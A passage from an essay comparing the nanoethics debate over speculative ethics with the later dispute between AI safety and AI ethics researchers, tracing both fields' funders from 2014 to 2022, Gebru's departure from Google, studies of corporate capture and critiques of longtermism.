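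Many of these arguments depend on a series of uncertain steps. Grunwald (2012), in *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung*, describes ethicists discussing the possible consequences of using products that engineers might develop if research took a certain course. If each of three steps has a one in three chance of happening, given that the earlier steps happen, the chance of all three happening is one in 27.

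Critics later made the same complaint about AI safety, that it treats a story about what a superintelligent machine might do as a problem for today's governments. But a safety researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% still treats it as uncertain. The dispute is then about whether any evidence supports that estimate.

Nordmann explained that one way the "if" disappears is by extending a trend. In 2002, paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40. According to the minutes of a workshop, such patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling words by concentration to transmitting thoughts. The forecast came closer than he expected. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a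 minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. But these devices decode the effort to speak, so his doubts about reading thoughts remain.

Another way is to make the sceptic prove that a predicted future won't happen. Nordmann's example was a 2006 argument by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, later one of the best-known writers on AI safety, that it was a big assumption to expect no human-level AI by 2050. Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and compared this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. This was unfair to Bostrom, who concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which can be worth doing even when it is much less likely than not.

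Nordmann wrote that ethical concern is "a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures". While ethicists discussed machines that read minds, he said, doctors were already using electrodes deep in the brain to treat tremors and depression, with disturbing effects on mood. Nordmann and Rip (2009) returned to this argument in *Mind the gap revisited*. Defenders of speculation said that raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores the other questions an ethicist could have worked on. Critics of AI safety would later make the same argument, the Distraction Argument, when they said that speculative risks drew attention away from discrimination and surveillance.

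Nordmann and Rip also observed that the technology's "most visionary promoters" were the first to call for ethical discussion, because an ethicist who debates a technology's distant effects makes it look more powerful. Critics of AI companies later made much the same argument about warnings of extinction. This version of the objection does concern someone's interests, but they are the interests of the technology's promoters, whoever pays the ethicist.

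Finally, Nordmann argued that much of the debate made no sense. In his view, people who ask whether technology could improve human beings have to treat a person as a set of separate traits that engineers can increase, so that "smart becomes smarter". He thought human abilities grow out of a whole life among other people, and that nobody can say what a better human species would be. The objection to the concept of general intelligence is similar. Nordmann also described the enthusiasts as a "predominantly white male community", a remark that would have fitted into the later attacks on AI safety.

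Nordmann accepted some thinking about the future, including concern about global warming, where people had first concluded that the trend was real or at least highly plausible. He also thought scholars should examine any vision that guides currently funded research. By that test, AGI became a proper subject once companies set out to build it, though Nordmann would start by asking why anyone should want it. Safety research on how present models misbehave is closer to what he recommended than to what he condemned.

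### Roache's reply and Grunwald's proposal

The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculation in 2008. According to King and colleagues, she argued that some speculative possibilities would be very good or very bad, and that people ought to find out which, so that they can pursue the good ones and avoid the bad ones. This takes ethical judgment, so she argued that ethicists ought to consider future possibilities. If they wait until a problem has arrived, science will develop without moral guidance.

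Roache argued that a possibility shouldn't be dismissed just because its probability is low. If a child were lost in a cave, she noted, most people would be horrified if nobody searched, even if rescuers would probably not find the child alive. King and colleagues replied that if several children were lost in different caves, rescuers would do better to start where they had the best chance. They added that there are infinitely many possible futures, so anyone who argues for considering them has to specify which ones. If any chance of catastrophe justified a ban, for instance, nobody could do chemistry, because some new compound might destroy the ozone layer.

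But their own rule, to favour the possibilities that matter most and are most likely, also weighs size against probability, so a small chance of a large enough harm can still matter a lot. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. The two sides disagree about what to do when nobody can estimate the probability, as with grey goo in 1986 and, according to many critics, with AI. If one person's guess at the probability is a thousand times another's, their estimates of expected deaths will also differ by a factor of a thousand.

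Roache also argued that bacteria resistant to every antibiotic clearly deserved attention, although they were not yet a problem. King and colleagues answer that resistant infections were already killing people. Both points are fair, and the line between present harm and future risk often seems hard to draw.

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, rejected most of the case against speculative nanoethics. He complained that Nordmann and Rip did not say what made a paper "too futuristic" or how many papers were. He found plenty of work on toxic particles and on justice for poor countries. He also argued that nobody can tell in advance which worries will prove idle.

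Grunwald replied that Nordmann and Rip wrongly assumed a fixed amount of attention. He argued that speculative questions had increased the total by drawing in philosophers of mind, anthropologists and STS scholars who would otherwise have ignored nanotechnology. But as with Häggström's shared pool, work on present problems still loses attention if speculation gained more than the total grew, and Grunwald measured neither amount. Researchers ran experiments on distraction only much later, and those experiments were about AI.

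He accepted one criticism, that conclusions drawn from a mere possibility can be arbitrary because the opposite may be just as possible. He therefore proposed calling the speculative work "explorative philosophy" and keeping it separate from applied ethics. Explorative philosophers would clarify concepts, identify questions that need better evidence and examine how much anyone knows about the imagined future, but they would not usually tell a government what to regulate. In *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, Diane Michelfelder similarly argued that speculative thinking lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unasked.

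Under Grunwald's proposal, a philosopher could study what control over a superintelligent machine would mean without claiming that one is coming. This would answer the complaint that speculation is treated as foresight, but it would not satisfy safety researchers who want governments to act soon, because Grunwald would postpone such action until there is better evidence.

### Where the comparison is weak

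One reader wrote, in a post that Altmetric collected, that Nordmann's critique "reads a lot like anti-AI safety claims". The arguments are alike, but speculative ethics was a small part of a large public programme, and no donor built a separate field around it. The same public bodies also supported the critics, so scholars on both sides could apply to the same sponsors. Nordmann coordinated a European Union report on converging technologies, and DEEPEN, a European Commission project, issued the slogan "Move away from speculative debate!", which Grunwald quotes.

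Grey goo appeared in newspapers and novels, but the argument over speculative ethics mostly stayed in journals, where people had little to gain by being rude. The critics also had no personal grievance like Gebru's against Google.

The two disputes also share some people. Roache worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Drexler later joined. James Martin's endowment helped support the institute, so part of the speculative side already had technology money, and AI safety partly grew out of the same circle. The critics overlap much less. Neither Gebru nor Bender took part in the nanotechnology dispute, and they might have behaved differently from the critics who did.

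### An objection without a feud

Despite the private money at Oxford, this case belongs mainly in the four-case table's row for other money and speculative future risk, where the entry is "strong objection, little hostility".

There is fairly good evidence that scholars did not need technology patrons to object to speculation. By 2009 critics had argued that speculative ethics treats possibilities as facts, takes attention from present problems and flatters the technology it discusses. None of these arguments was about billionaire funders, and they did not come only from the political left. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in 2007 in the conservative journal The New Atlantis, pointed out that bioethics had begun with existing medical practices, whereas scholars were trying to establish nanoethics before its subject existed.

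The evidence about hostility is weaker. Nordmann accused his opponents of "credulity and intellectual sleight of hand" and treated their way of arguing as illegitimate, but he kept working with them. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, by the physicist Richard Jones, describes how Nordmann opened a meeting of a European working group on the ethics of human enhancement by saying that he wasn't really in favour of studying the subject. Jones concluded that Nordmann wanted nanoethics to be "done more ethically".

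This is some evidence against the view that speculative ideas are enough to cause hostility, whoever funds them. It would be stronger evidence if the critics had had as much to lose as the AI ethics researchers did. The angriest words came from Smalley, who was not an ethicist. He was defending a publicly funded science and thought Drexler was damaging its reputation.

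## Two fields and their sponsors, 2014 to 2021

AI safety and AI ethics shared some of their early sponsors. Both fields took much of their early money from technology companies and people who had become rich in technology, whereas scholars on both sides of the nanotechnology dispute had applied to public agencies. Ethics researchers therefore had to judge technology money in their own field as well as in AI safety. Their judgments are the main evidence for the table's row on technology money and present harm.

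### The first donors to AI safety

In 2014 AI safety consisted of a few small groups, such as Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which relied on private donations. That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about how a machine far more intelligent than humans might escape their control, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter.

In January 2015 Musk took part in a conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark. He then gave the institute $10 million. He said he did so because leading AI researchers thought AI safety was important and he agreed with them (Siegel 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields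 such as economics, law and ethics (CSER 2015).

The institute offered $6 million of this in an open competition. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism and funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000. Its staff explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. The institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. One was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, but the first large technology gift to AI safety also paid for less speculative work on topics an ethics researcher might have studied, including systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons.

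Donors and researchers often knew one another well. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, disclosed that two GiveWell analysts shared a house with the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had submitted two proposals. Agre described a similarly close agreement between AI researchers and ARPA.

A year later the foundation helped the computer scientist Stuart Russell start a centre for AI safety at Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), it gave $5,555,550 over five years. Russell already had about $280,000 from the US military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity endowed by a soap manufacturer. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. AI safety could therefore attract money from outside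 technology. But Open Philanthropy's grant was about seven times as large per year as the Leverhulme Trust's, and the foundation knew of no one else likely to pay for the centre soon.

In December 2015 a group of donors pledged $1 billion to start OpenAI, a non-profit research company. They included Musk, Peter Thiel, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud-computing business. OpenAI (2015) said that human-level AI could do great good or great damage, and that a leading research institution ought to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The company received much less than was pledged. In 2024 it said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

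In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained its grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years and acknowledged that OpenAI spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. The foundation thought it could reduce the danger more by working closely with an organization that might build transformative AI than by funding only research on risk. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. The foundation also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei.

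Through the grant, a donor who feared advanced AI was helping to pay for its development, an unusually awkward fact that later critics could use. Someone could object to the grant without doubting that the danger was real, and the more seriously she took the danger, the more the grant might alarm her.

### The first donors to AI ethics

The research institute Data & Society, which the Microsoft researcher danah boyd founded in New York, also began with technology money. Its *Funder list* has only Microsoft and its research division for 2013. For 2014 it adds the National Science Foundation and several charitable foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Sloan. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* put MacArthur's early support at $1.2 million. Microsoft last appears on the list in 2017. By then the institute had many other sponsors and could do without Microsoft, which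 might not have been true at the start.

Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded AI Now, a research institute on the social effects of AI. They held a symposium with the White House in 2016, and NYU Tandon's *The AI World Will Listen to These Women in 2018* dates the institute's official launch to the autumn of 2017. *The AI Now Institute*, published by Luminate, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group, records a 2017 grant of $1.5 million. The Ford Foundation gave $250,000 for a position on AI and civil rights. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile by a conservative research group, also names Microsoft Research and Google's AI company DeepMind among past funders.

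The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund supported several of these groups. It began in January 2017 with $27 million, of which Hoffman and the Omidyar Network each gave $10 million, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). About three quarters of the money came from two technology fortunes. In the first round of grants, MIT and Harvard received $5.9 million and seven other organisations shared $1.7 million, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. The seven included AI Now, Data & Society and FAT ML, a series of workshops on fairness in machine learning.

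FAT ML's grant was for a research conference. The first FAT* conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, met in New York in 2018. The conference took the name FAccT after its 2020 meeting. It became the main conference in AI ethics, and Google was one of its corporate sponsors. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* says that sponsors help keep the conference affordable, but acknowledges that outside money raises concerns about its independence.

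In their first rounds, the AI safety programme awarded about $7.2 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, and the ethics fund awarded about $7.6 million. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was much larger, but some of the best-known ethics researchers had salaries from Google and Microsoft. Hoffman helped start OpenAI and then gave heavily to ethics, so rejecting research because he funded it would have meant rejecting work in both fields.

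### Crawford's essay of June 2016

*Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* (Crawford, 2016), an essay for the New York Times, brought the complaint that AI safety distracts from present harm to a wide audience. Crawford was then a principal researcher at Microsoft. The essay appeared seventeen months after Musk's gift and six months after the founding of OpenAI, so AI safety was no longer poorly funded when she objected.

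Crawford's main claim was that fear of superintelligent machines distracts people from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". One of her examples was Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. She also cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly marked 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk. The company that made the software replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

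These cases showed that AI was already doing harm, but not that anyone was neglecting that harm because they were worried about superintelligence. Crawford gave no evidence of what readers, officials or researchers would have focused on otherwise. Her claim that the worry was a distraction could also be true even if the worry was justified, since a real but distant danger can still distract people.

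In the ending, which Boing Boing reprinted, she also observed that the loudest voices were "affluent white men", and suggested that "perhaps for them" an intelligent predator was the biggest threat. For people who already faced discrimination, she argued, the threats had arrived. Her criticism is close to Haraway's argument that people see from particular positions. It concerns the people who voice the fear more than those who pay for research on it, and the loudest voices could have stayed the same even if a public agency had replaced every donor. Musk did both, but Bostrom, whom she also named, was an academic.

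Crawford mentioned money in only one clause, where she wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom "have attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She described the warnings as bringing in the money, and did not claim that donors decided what safety researchers asked or stood to gain from the answers. Nor did she mention that Musk had given some of the money. It mattered to her argument because safety was competing for resources that others could have used. She thought the wealthy had too much influence over AI in general and argued that it matters who sits on company boards, but she did not make the charge of capture that Gebru made in 2022.

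The essay is dismissive, as the word "hand-wringing" shows, but Crawford did not deny that superintelligence was a proper subject of study, and her position was closer to sharp disagreement than to hostility. Four months later, she and the law professor Ryan Calo repeated the complaint in Nature, arguing in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. They wanted researchers to examine how those systems affect communities at every stage from conception to regulation.

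People with different sympathies could make the same argument. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought people should worry about job losses instead. An executive building AI and a critic of the industry both called the fear a distraction, so people could reach that judgment without being suspicious of technology money.

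### Near-term and long-term concerns

A few scholars tried to reconcile the two sides before the dispute became bitter. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risk, described two factions of AI experts, "presentist" and "futurist", and argued that both should want developers to care about society. The best-known diagnosis, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, described one camp concerned with immediate, fairly clear problems and another concerned with more distant, uncertain ones. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the division was a mistake because the two sets of problems are connected. For instance, the rules governments make for today's systems may shape how they treat more powerful ones.

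In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up several differences. Researchers can differ over which AI capabilities they study, when the effects will occur, and how certain and extreme those effects are. Facial recognition, for example, already exists, but it could have extreme and lasting effects if it helped a government stay in power for a century. A researcher who worried about that would belong to both camps or neither.

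Neither explanation involves donors. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the division as one of time and uncertainty, and none of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four differences concerns funding. This is weak support for the view that the original disagreement was about ideas, because people who want to reconcile two groups have a reason not to ask who funds them. Cave's centre in Cambridge was founded with money from the Leverhulme Trust and had also received a grant from the ethics fund. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose founders included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both worked among people who studied long-term risk, so they may have found the subject less strange than Crawford did.

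Later events also suggest that ethics researchers' doubt about whether dangerous AI would arrive at all mattered more to the split than how far off it was. Häggström wanted to drop the terms "near-term" and "long-term" because forecasts of dangerous AI had fallen from decades to, in many cases, less than ten years. If the camps had divided mainly over timing, shorter forecasts should have brought them closer together. They did not, probably because ethics researchers did not believe the forecasts.

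### Suspicion of "ethical AI"

AI ethics researchers began to criticise their own sponsors well before most of them wrote about the sponsors of AI safety. In 2019 the National Science Foundation started a programme on fairness in AI. Amazon would pay half of the roughly $20 million cost, and the foundation chose the projects. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler objected in Nature that industry was shaping the science and the rules by which society would judge it. Because he also wanted more public money for research on fairness, this is an unusually clear case of objecting to the funder rather than the subject. Benkler was a director of the Berkman Klein Center, one of the two main recipients of the ethics fund, so taking money from technology founders had not kept him from criticising a technology company.

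Rodrigo Ochigame went further later that year in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, an article for The Intercept. Ochigame had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, the other main recipient. The lab's director, Joi Ito, had resigned after reports that he took money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame distinguished three kinds of regulation. Governments could leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical changes that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban a technology. Technology companies preferred the first two, and Ochigame argued that the companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid the third.

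One example was software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A researcher can adjust it so that it makes similar errors for different racial groups, and a company can sell the adjusted version. An activist may say that courts should not use it at all. Ochigame thought corporate money encouraged the first approach. According to the article, the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded, gave California recommendations on such software that the Media Lab's researchers found too accepting of its use.

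Ochigame was close to hostile, presenting much of "ethical AI" as part of a lobbying campaign. The article is the strongest evidence that technology money can discredit even research on present harm. But Ochigame still thought surveillance and predictive policing were serious harms, and wanted research that would support legal limits on them. Ochigame complained that sponsors had changed which answers people could give. The article describes events Ochigame took part in, so readers have to rely partly on one participant's account of other people's purposes.

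### Gebru's departure from Google

Before she joined Google in 2018, Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. While there, she and Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, tested three commercial programs, including one of Microsoft's, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft had therefore paid a researcher who publicly criticised its product, which gave Gebru some reason to think she could do similar work at Google.

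In 2020 she, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of making language models ever larger. They argued that training them takes a lot of energy, while the people who suffer most from climate change benefit least from the models. They also argued that collecting text from the internet favours those who write most of it. OpenAI had built one training set from links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of the site's American users were men. They repeated Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning, compared a language model to a parrot that strings words together by chance, and warned that fluent output can make readers think the model understands them.

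This last argument objected to an idea, and its target was the companies that built language models. The paper also criticized the race for larger models for drawing researchers away from the study of language understanding. This was the Distraction Argument again, but the distraction was Google's own kind of research rather than AI safety.

The two accounts of Gebru's departure agree on most of the events. In November 2020 a manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She said that if Google refused, she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how the company treated women and minorities. On 2 December a manager wrote that Google accepted her resignation and was making it effective immediately because parts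 of that email were inconsistent with what the company expected of a manager.

Gebru says that Google dismissed her, and that she had not resigned but had expected to discuss her conditions. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, and that reviewers needed two weeks. He said the paper did not meet the company's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru had made demands and that Google respected her decision to leave. Members of her team answered that reviewers often approved papers at short notice, and about 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents.

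Whichever account is right, the dispute was between a company and its employees over research on present harms, and AI safety had no obvious part in it. The dispute probably gave Gebru and her supporters a stronger reason to distrust technology companies, but it cannot have caused their doubts about language models, which were already in the paper.

FAccT responded by suspending Google's sponsorship in March 2021. That same month it published the Stochastic Parrots paper, which Google had partly funded through its authors' salaries. Corporate money apparently did not make research illegitimate in the organisers' view, though a company's behaviour could make it unacceptable as a sponsor.

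### Studies of capture

Several researchers then tried to show how far AI ethics depended on industry. The widest survey was Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which appeared as a conference paper in 2021. The Abdallas compared the technology industry with the tobacco industry, which had funded research for decades to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. They then searched public records for the funding of 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto.

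The Abdallas could identify funding sources for 83 of the professors. Of these, 58% (48) had received a grant, fellowship or similar support from one of fourteen large technology companies, a group in which they included OpenAI. The share was also 58% among professors who worked on AI ethics. When they also counted past jobs, internships and other financial ties, the share among ethics professors rose to 97% (32 of 33).

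These figures show that ties to industry were normal at four leading universities. They may not represent other places, and the 58% leaves out the 52 professors whose funding the Abdallas couldn't identify. If none of those had corporate money, the share would be 36%. A tie may not change a researcher's conclusions, and an internship ten years ago is a weaker tie than a current grant. The Abdallas did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so they measured opportunities for capture rather than capture itself. Mohamed Abdalla reported that he had interned at Google and that one of his sponsors, the Vector Institute, got about a third of its money from industry.

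Whittaker argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that academics' dependence on companies for data and computing power was a bigger problem than grants. She attributed most of AI's recent progress to using far more of both on fairly old methods. Only a few companies had enough, so academics who wanted to do leading work had to borrow from them, even if their universities refused every corporate donation. She compared this with the US military's hold on science in the Cold War, which Agre had also written about. Whittaker had helped lead protests at Google and left the company in 2019. Her argument would apply equally to AI safety researchers who need access to the largest models, although she was not writing about them.

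FAccT's own members made the same criticism of their conference. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) started with medicine and public health, where researchers know that a conflict of interest can arise when a company pays someone to evaluate its product. Its main example was a paper the conference had accepted in 2021. The company pymetrics, which sold software for screening job applicants, paid academics at Northeastern University to audit its program, and some of its employees co-authored the paper.

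The auditors tested whether the program met the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. They concluded that pymetrics had implemented the test as it claimed. The paper disclosed the payment, but Young and colleagues thought disclosure was not enough, because the company had helped decide which question the auditors asked. A program can pass the four-fifths test and still reject good applicants for reasons unrelated to the job.

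This was a clear objection to funders, since the subject was discrimination in hiring and the critics belonged to the same community. They asked the conference to develop better rules on conflicts of interest, make room for activists and people whom algorithms had harmed, and encourage open disagreement, but they did not want it to drop the subject. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a study of the conference, included responses from participants, some of whom voiced similar fears. One wrote of industry research that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask". Another wanted the conference to be more careful about giving important positions to people from large companies.

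Some institutions changed their policies. The organisers of the FAccT conference commissioned a study of its funding. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023) includes the paper by Young and her colleagues and a letter of concern among its materials. The AI Now Institute reports that it has taken no money from corporate donors since mid-2022. This excluded companies whose products it examines, but not everyone who had made a fortune in technology, and InfluenceWatch still listed Luminate and the Omidyar Network among AI Now's funders in 2024.

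### Who paid for DAIR

In December 2021, a year after she left Google, Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). TIME describes part of its work as research on the technology industry's dependence on low-paid workers, many of them in poorer countries. DAIR began with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center. Most of this was "other money" by the table's definition, though it still came from large fortunes made in cars, insurance, oil and finance.

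The exception is the Kapor Center. Mitch Kapor became rich from the software company Lotus, and he and his wife, Freada Kapor Klein, later used much of their money to bring more black and Latino people into technology. Gebru accepted money from Kapor, who shared many of her aims. This suggests that she cared less about how a donor had become rich than about what he wanted and whether he could control her. So when she later attacked Musk, Thiel and Bankman-Fried, their beliefs may have troubled her more than their industry did.

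### Kindness to one's own side

The table's row for technology money and present harm can now read "sponsors attacked, most research accepted". Benkler, Whittaker, the Abdallas, and Young and her colleagues all thought that companies had too much influence over AI ethics, but none concluded that people should stop studying discrimination or surveillance. This suggests that technology money alone was not enough to make critics reject a field, since they did not reject their own.

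One explanation is that they approved of the field's questions and only wanted better answers, which would make ideas more important than funders. This fits the remedies they proposed, since protecting research from its sponsors makes little sense unless the research is worth doing. On this view, a critic who thinks AI safety's questions are foolish would see no point in finding it a better donor.

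Another explanation is that people are kinder to their own side. An ethics researcher who declared her whole field illegitimate would be attacking her friends and perhaps damaging her career. She could say the same of AI safety without those risks, and might gain if money moved from that field to hers. She would also know colleagues who had published results that embarrassed a sponsor, as Gebru had at Microsoft, but might know nobody in AI safety who had done the same. Trusting her colleagues more could therefore be reasonable, even if AI safety researchers were equally independent.

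Separating these explanations requires knowing how ethics researchers treated outsiders' work on present harms when technology money funded it. The 2015 grants offer a small test, because Musk's money paid for research on explaining decisions and controlling weapons. No prominent ethics critic seems to have denounced those projects for taking his money. That fits the view that ideas mattered more than funders, but the grants were small and the critics may not have known about them.

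Ochigame's case supports the other explanation. Ochigame, who judged "ethical AI" most harshly, had left the Media Lab and no longer had much reason to protect the field, while those who stayed mostly asked for reforms. But one case is weak evidence, and Ochigame may have left because of that harsh judgment.

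## Effective-altruist money and Gebru's essay, 2021 to 2022

AI safety's donors had far more to spend in 2021 and 2022 than when Elon Musk made his gift in 2015. Critics also became harsher in these years. The philosopher Émile Torres called longtermism dangerous, and Timnit Gebru then attacked AI safety itself. Because the money and the hostility rose together, timing alone cannot show whether one caused the other. But Torres and Gebru explained their reasons at length, so readers can check how much those reasons depend on the donors.

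### The new money

Campos and Schiff estimate in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million for work on extreme AI risks by 2023. Its grants had grown over time. In 2021 the foundation gave Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley about $11.4 million over five years, twice as much as in 2016. It also gave $9.4 million to Redwood Research, a new AI safety laboratory.

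Sam Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and in February 2022 his foundation started the Future Fund. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps $1 billion, for projects meant to improve the long-term future. AI was only one of its causes. By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million.

The largest sums were investments in Anthropic, an AI company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million first round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. In April 2022, Bankman-Fried led the $580 million second round, about $500 million of which came from FTX. The two rounds totaled $704 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy had given to the whole field by 2023. As with the grant to OpenAI, people who worried about advanced AI were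 helping to fund its development.

Gebru's institute, DAIR, had started a few months earlier with $3.7 million. The comparison is unfair because training large models costs much more than running a small research institute. Still, an ethics researcher who believed the two fields were competing for resources could see that AI safety was getting more of them.

### Torres against longtermism

Torres had spent ten years in the movement and worked largely on AI safety, as Torres later told Tech Policy Press. In 2021 Torres published two essays against the movement's philosophy, "The Dangerous Ideas of 'Longtermism' and 'Existential Risk'" in Current Affairs and "Against Longtermism" in Aeon.

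One of Torres's objections was to the definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermists such as Nick Bostrom thought those prospects included spreading through space and using technology to make people better than human. By that definition, a world where everyone lived comfortably but never became more than human could count as a catastrophe.

Torres also objected to longtermist arithmetic. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. If each person lives a century, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> lives on average, or 100 million. Someone who reasons this way could rank a tiny change in a remote risk above ending a famine. Torres feared that powerful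 people might use the same reasoning to excuse serious harm to people alive today, as earlier believers in utopia had done.

Many longtermists reply that respect for people's rights limits what anyone may do for the future, regardless of the arithmetic. They also point out that preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war would help people alive now. The case for AI safety does not depend on the arithmetic either, as Häggström argues.

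Torres mentioned donors, including Tallinn and Peter Thiel, mainly to show how much influence the ideas had gained. Torres thought the money made the ideas more dangerous, but longtermism's calculations give the same results no matter who funds them. The essays are therefore good evidence that someone could be hostile to longtermism because of its ideas more than a year before FTX collapsed. They are weaker evidence about AI ethics researchers, because Torres came to the dispute from the AI safety side.

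### Two camps in August 2022

On 10 August 2022 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper described the quarrel for a general audience in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022). She wrote that the two groups were often working on similar problems, but called them "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other".

In her account, ethics researchers complained that the alignment camp ignored real problems and obsessed over future ones that might never arrive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, partly agreed, writing that some people who worked on long-term policy tended to "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms. Many alignment researchers thought much of the ethics work at leading AI companies was public relations that let them look concerned without changing what they built.

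In Piper's summary of the two complaints, only the one against the ethics camp was about what a funder gained. The ethics camp complained about the safety camp's priorities and speculation. Piper was sympathetic to effective altruism, and Vox later disclosed that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded a grant to the section she wrote for, so she might have been slow to notice complaints about donors. She did report criticism of the safety side, though.

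Gebru's article shows that the hostility was public by August 2022, three months before FTX failed, so the FTX scandal did not start it. The article doesn't rule out money as a cause, because donors to AI safety had already been spending heavily for some time.

Some effective altruists wanted to make peace with Gebru's camp. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the movement's forum, described the camp as seemingly natural allies and called Gebru's dismissal from Google unfair. But sympathy over Google had not won her over, and the post also quoted a tweet in which she wrote of "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit".

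### Gebru's chain of causes

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. On 30 November, Gebru made the most influential case against AI safety's donors in an essay in WIRED.

Gebru argued that billionaires who thought a machine with general intelligence could save or destroy humanity had paid for institutes and companies that were supposed to make it safe. Because research priorities follow funding, she argued, this money changed what AI researchers worked on. In her account, pursuing general intelligence led OpenAI to release the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and others raced to build large models. She argued that these systems repeated prejudices, relied on badly paid workers and used people's work without their consent, so the harm fell mostly on people already marginalised.

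Some links in this chain depend on the donors much more than others.

| Link | Kind of objection | If other funders had paid for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Donors pay for institutes and companies | Funders | The link disappears |
| The institutes and companies change the research agenda | Funders | It weakens, unless the new funders had the same priorities |
| The agenda leads to larger models | Ideas | It stands |
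| Larger models harm marginalised people | Ideas | It stands |

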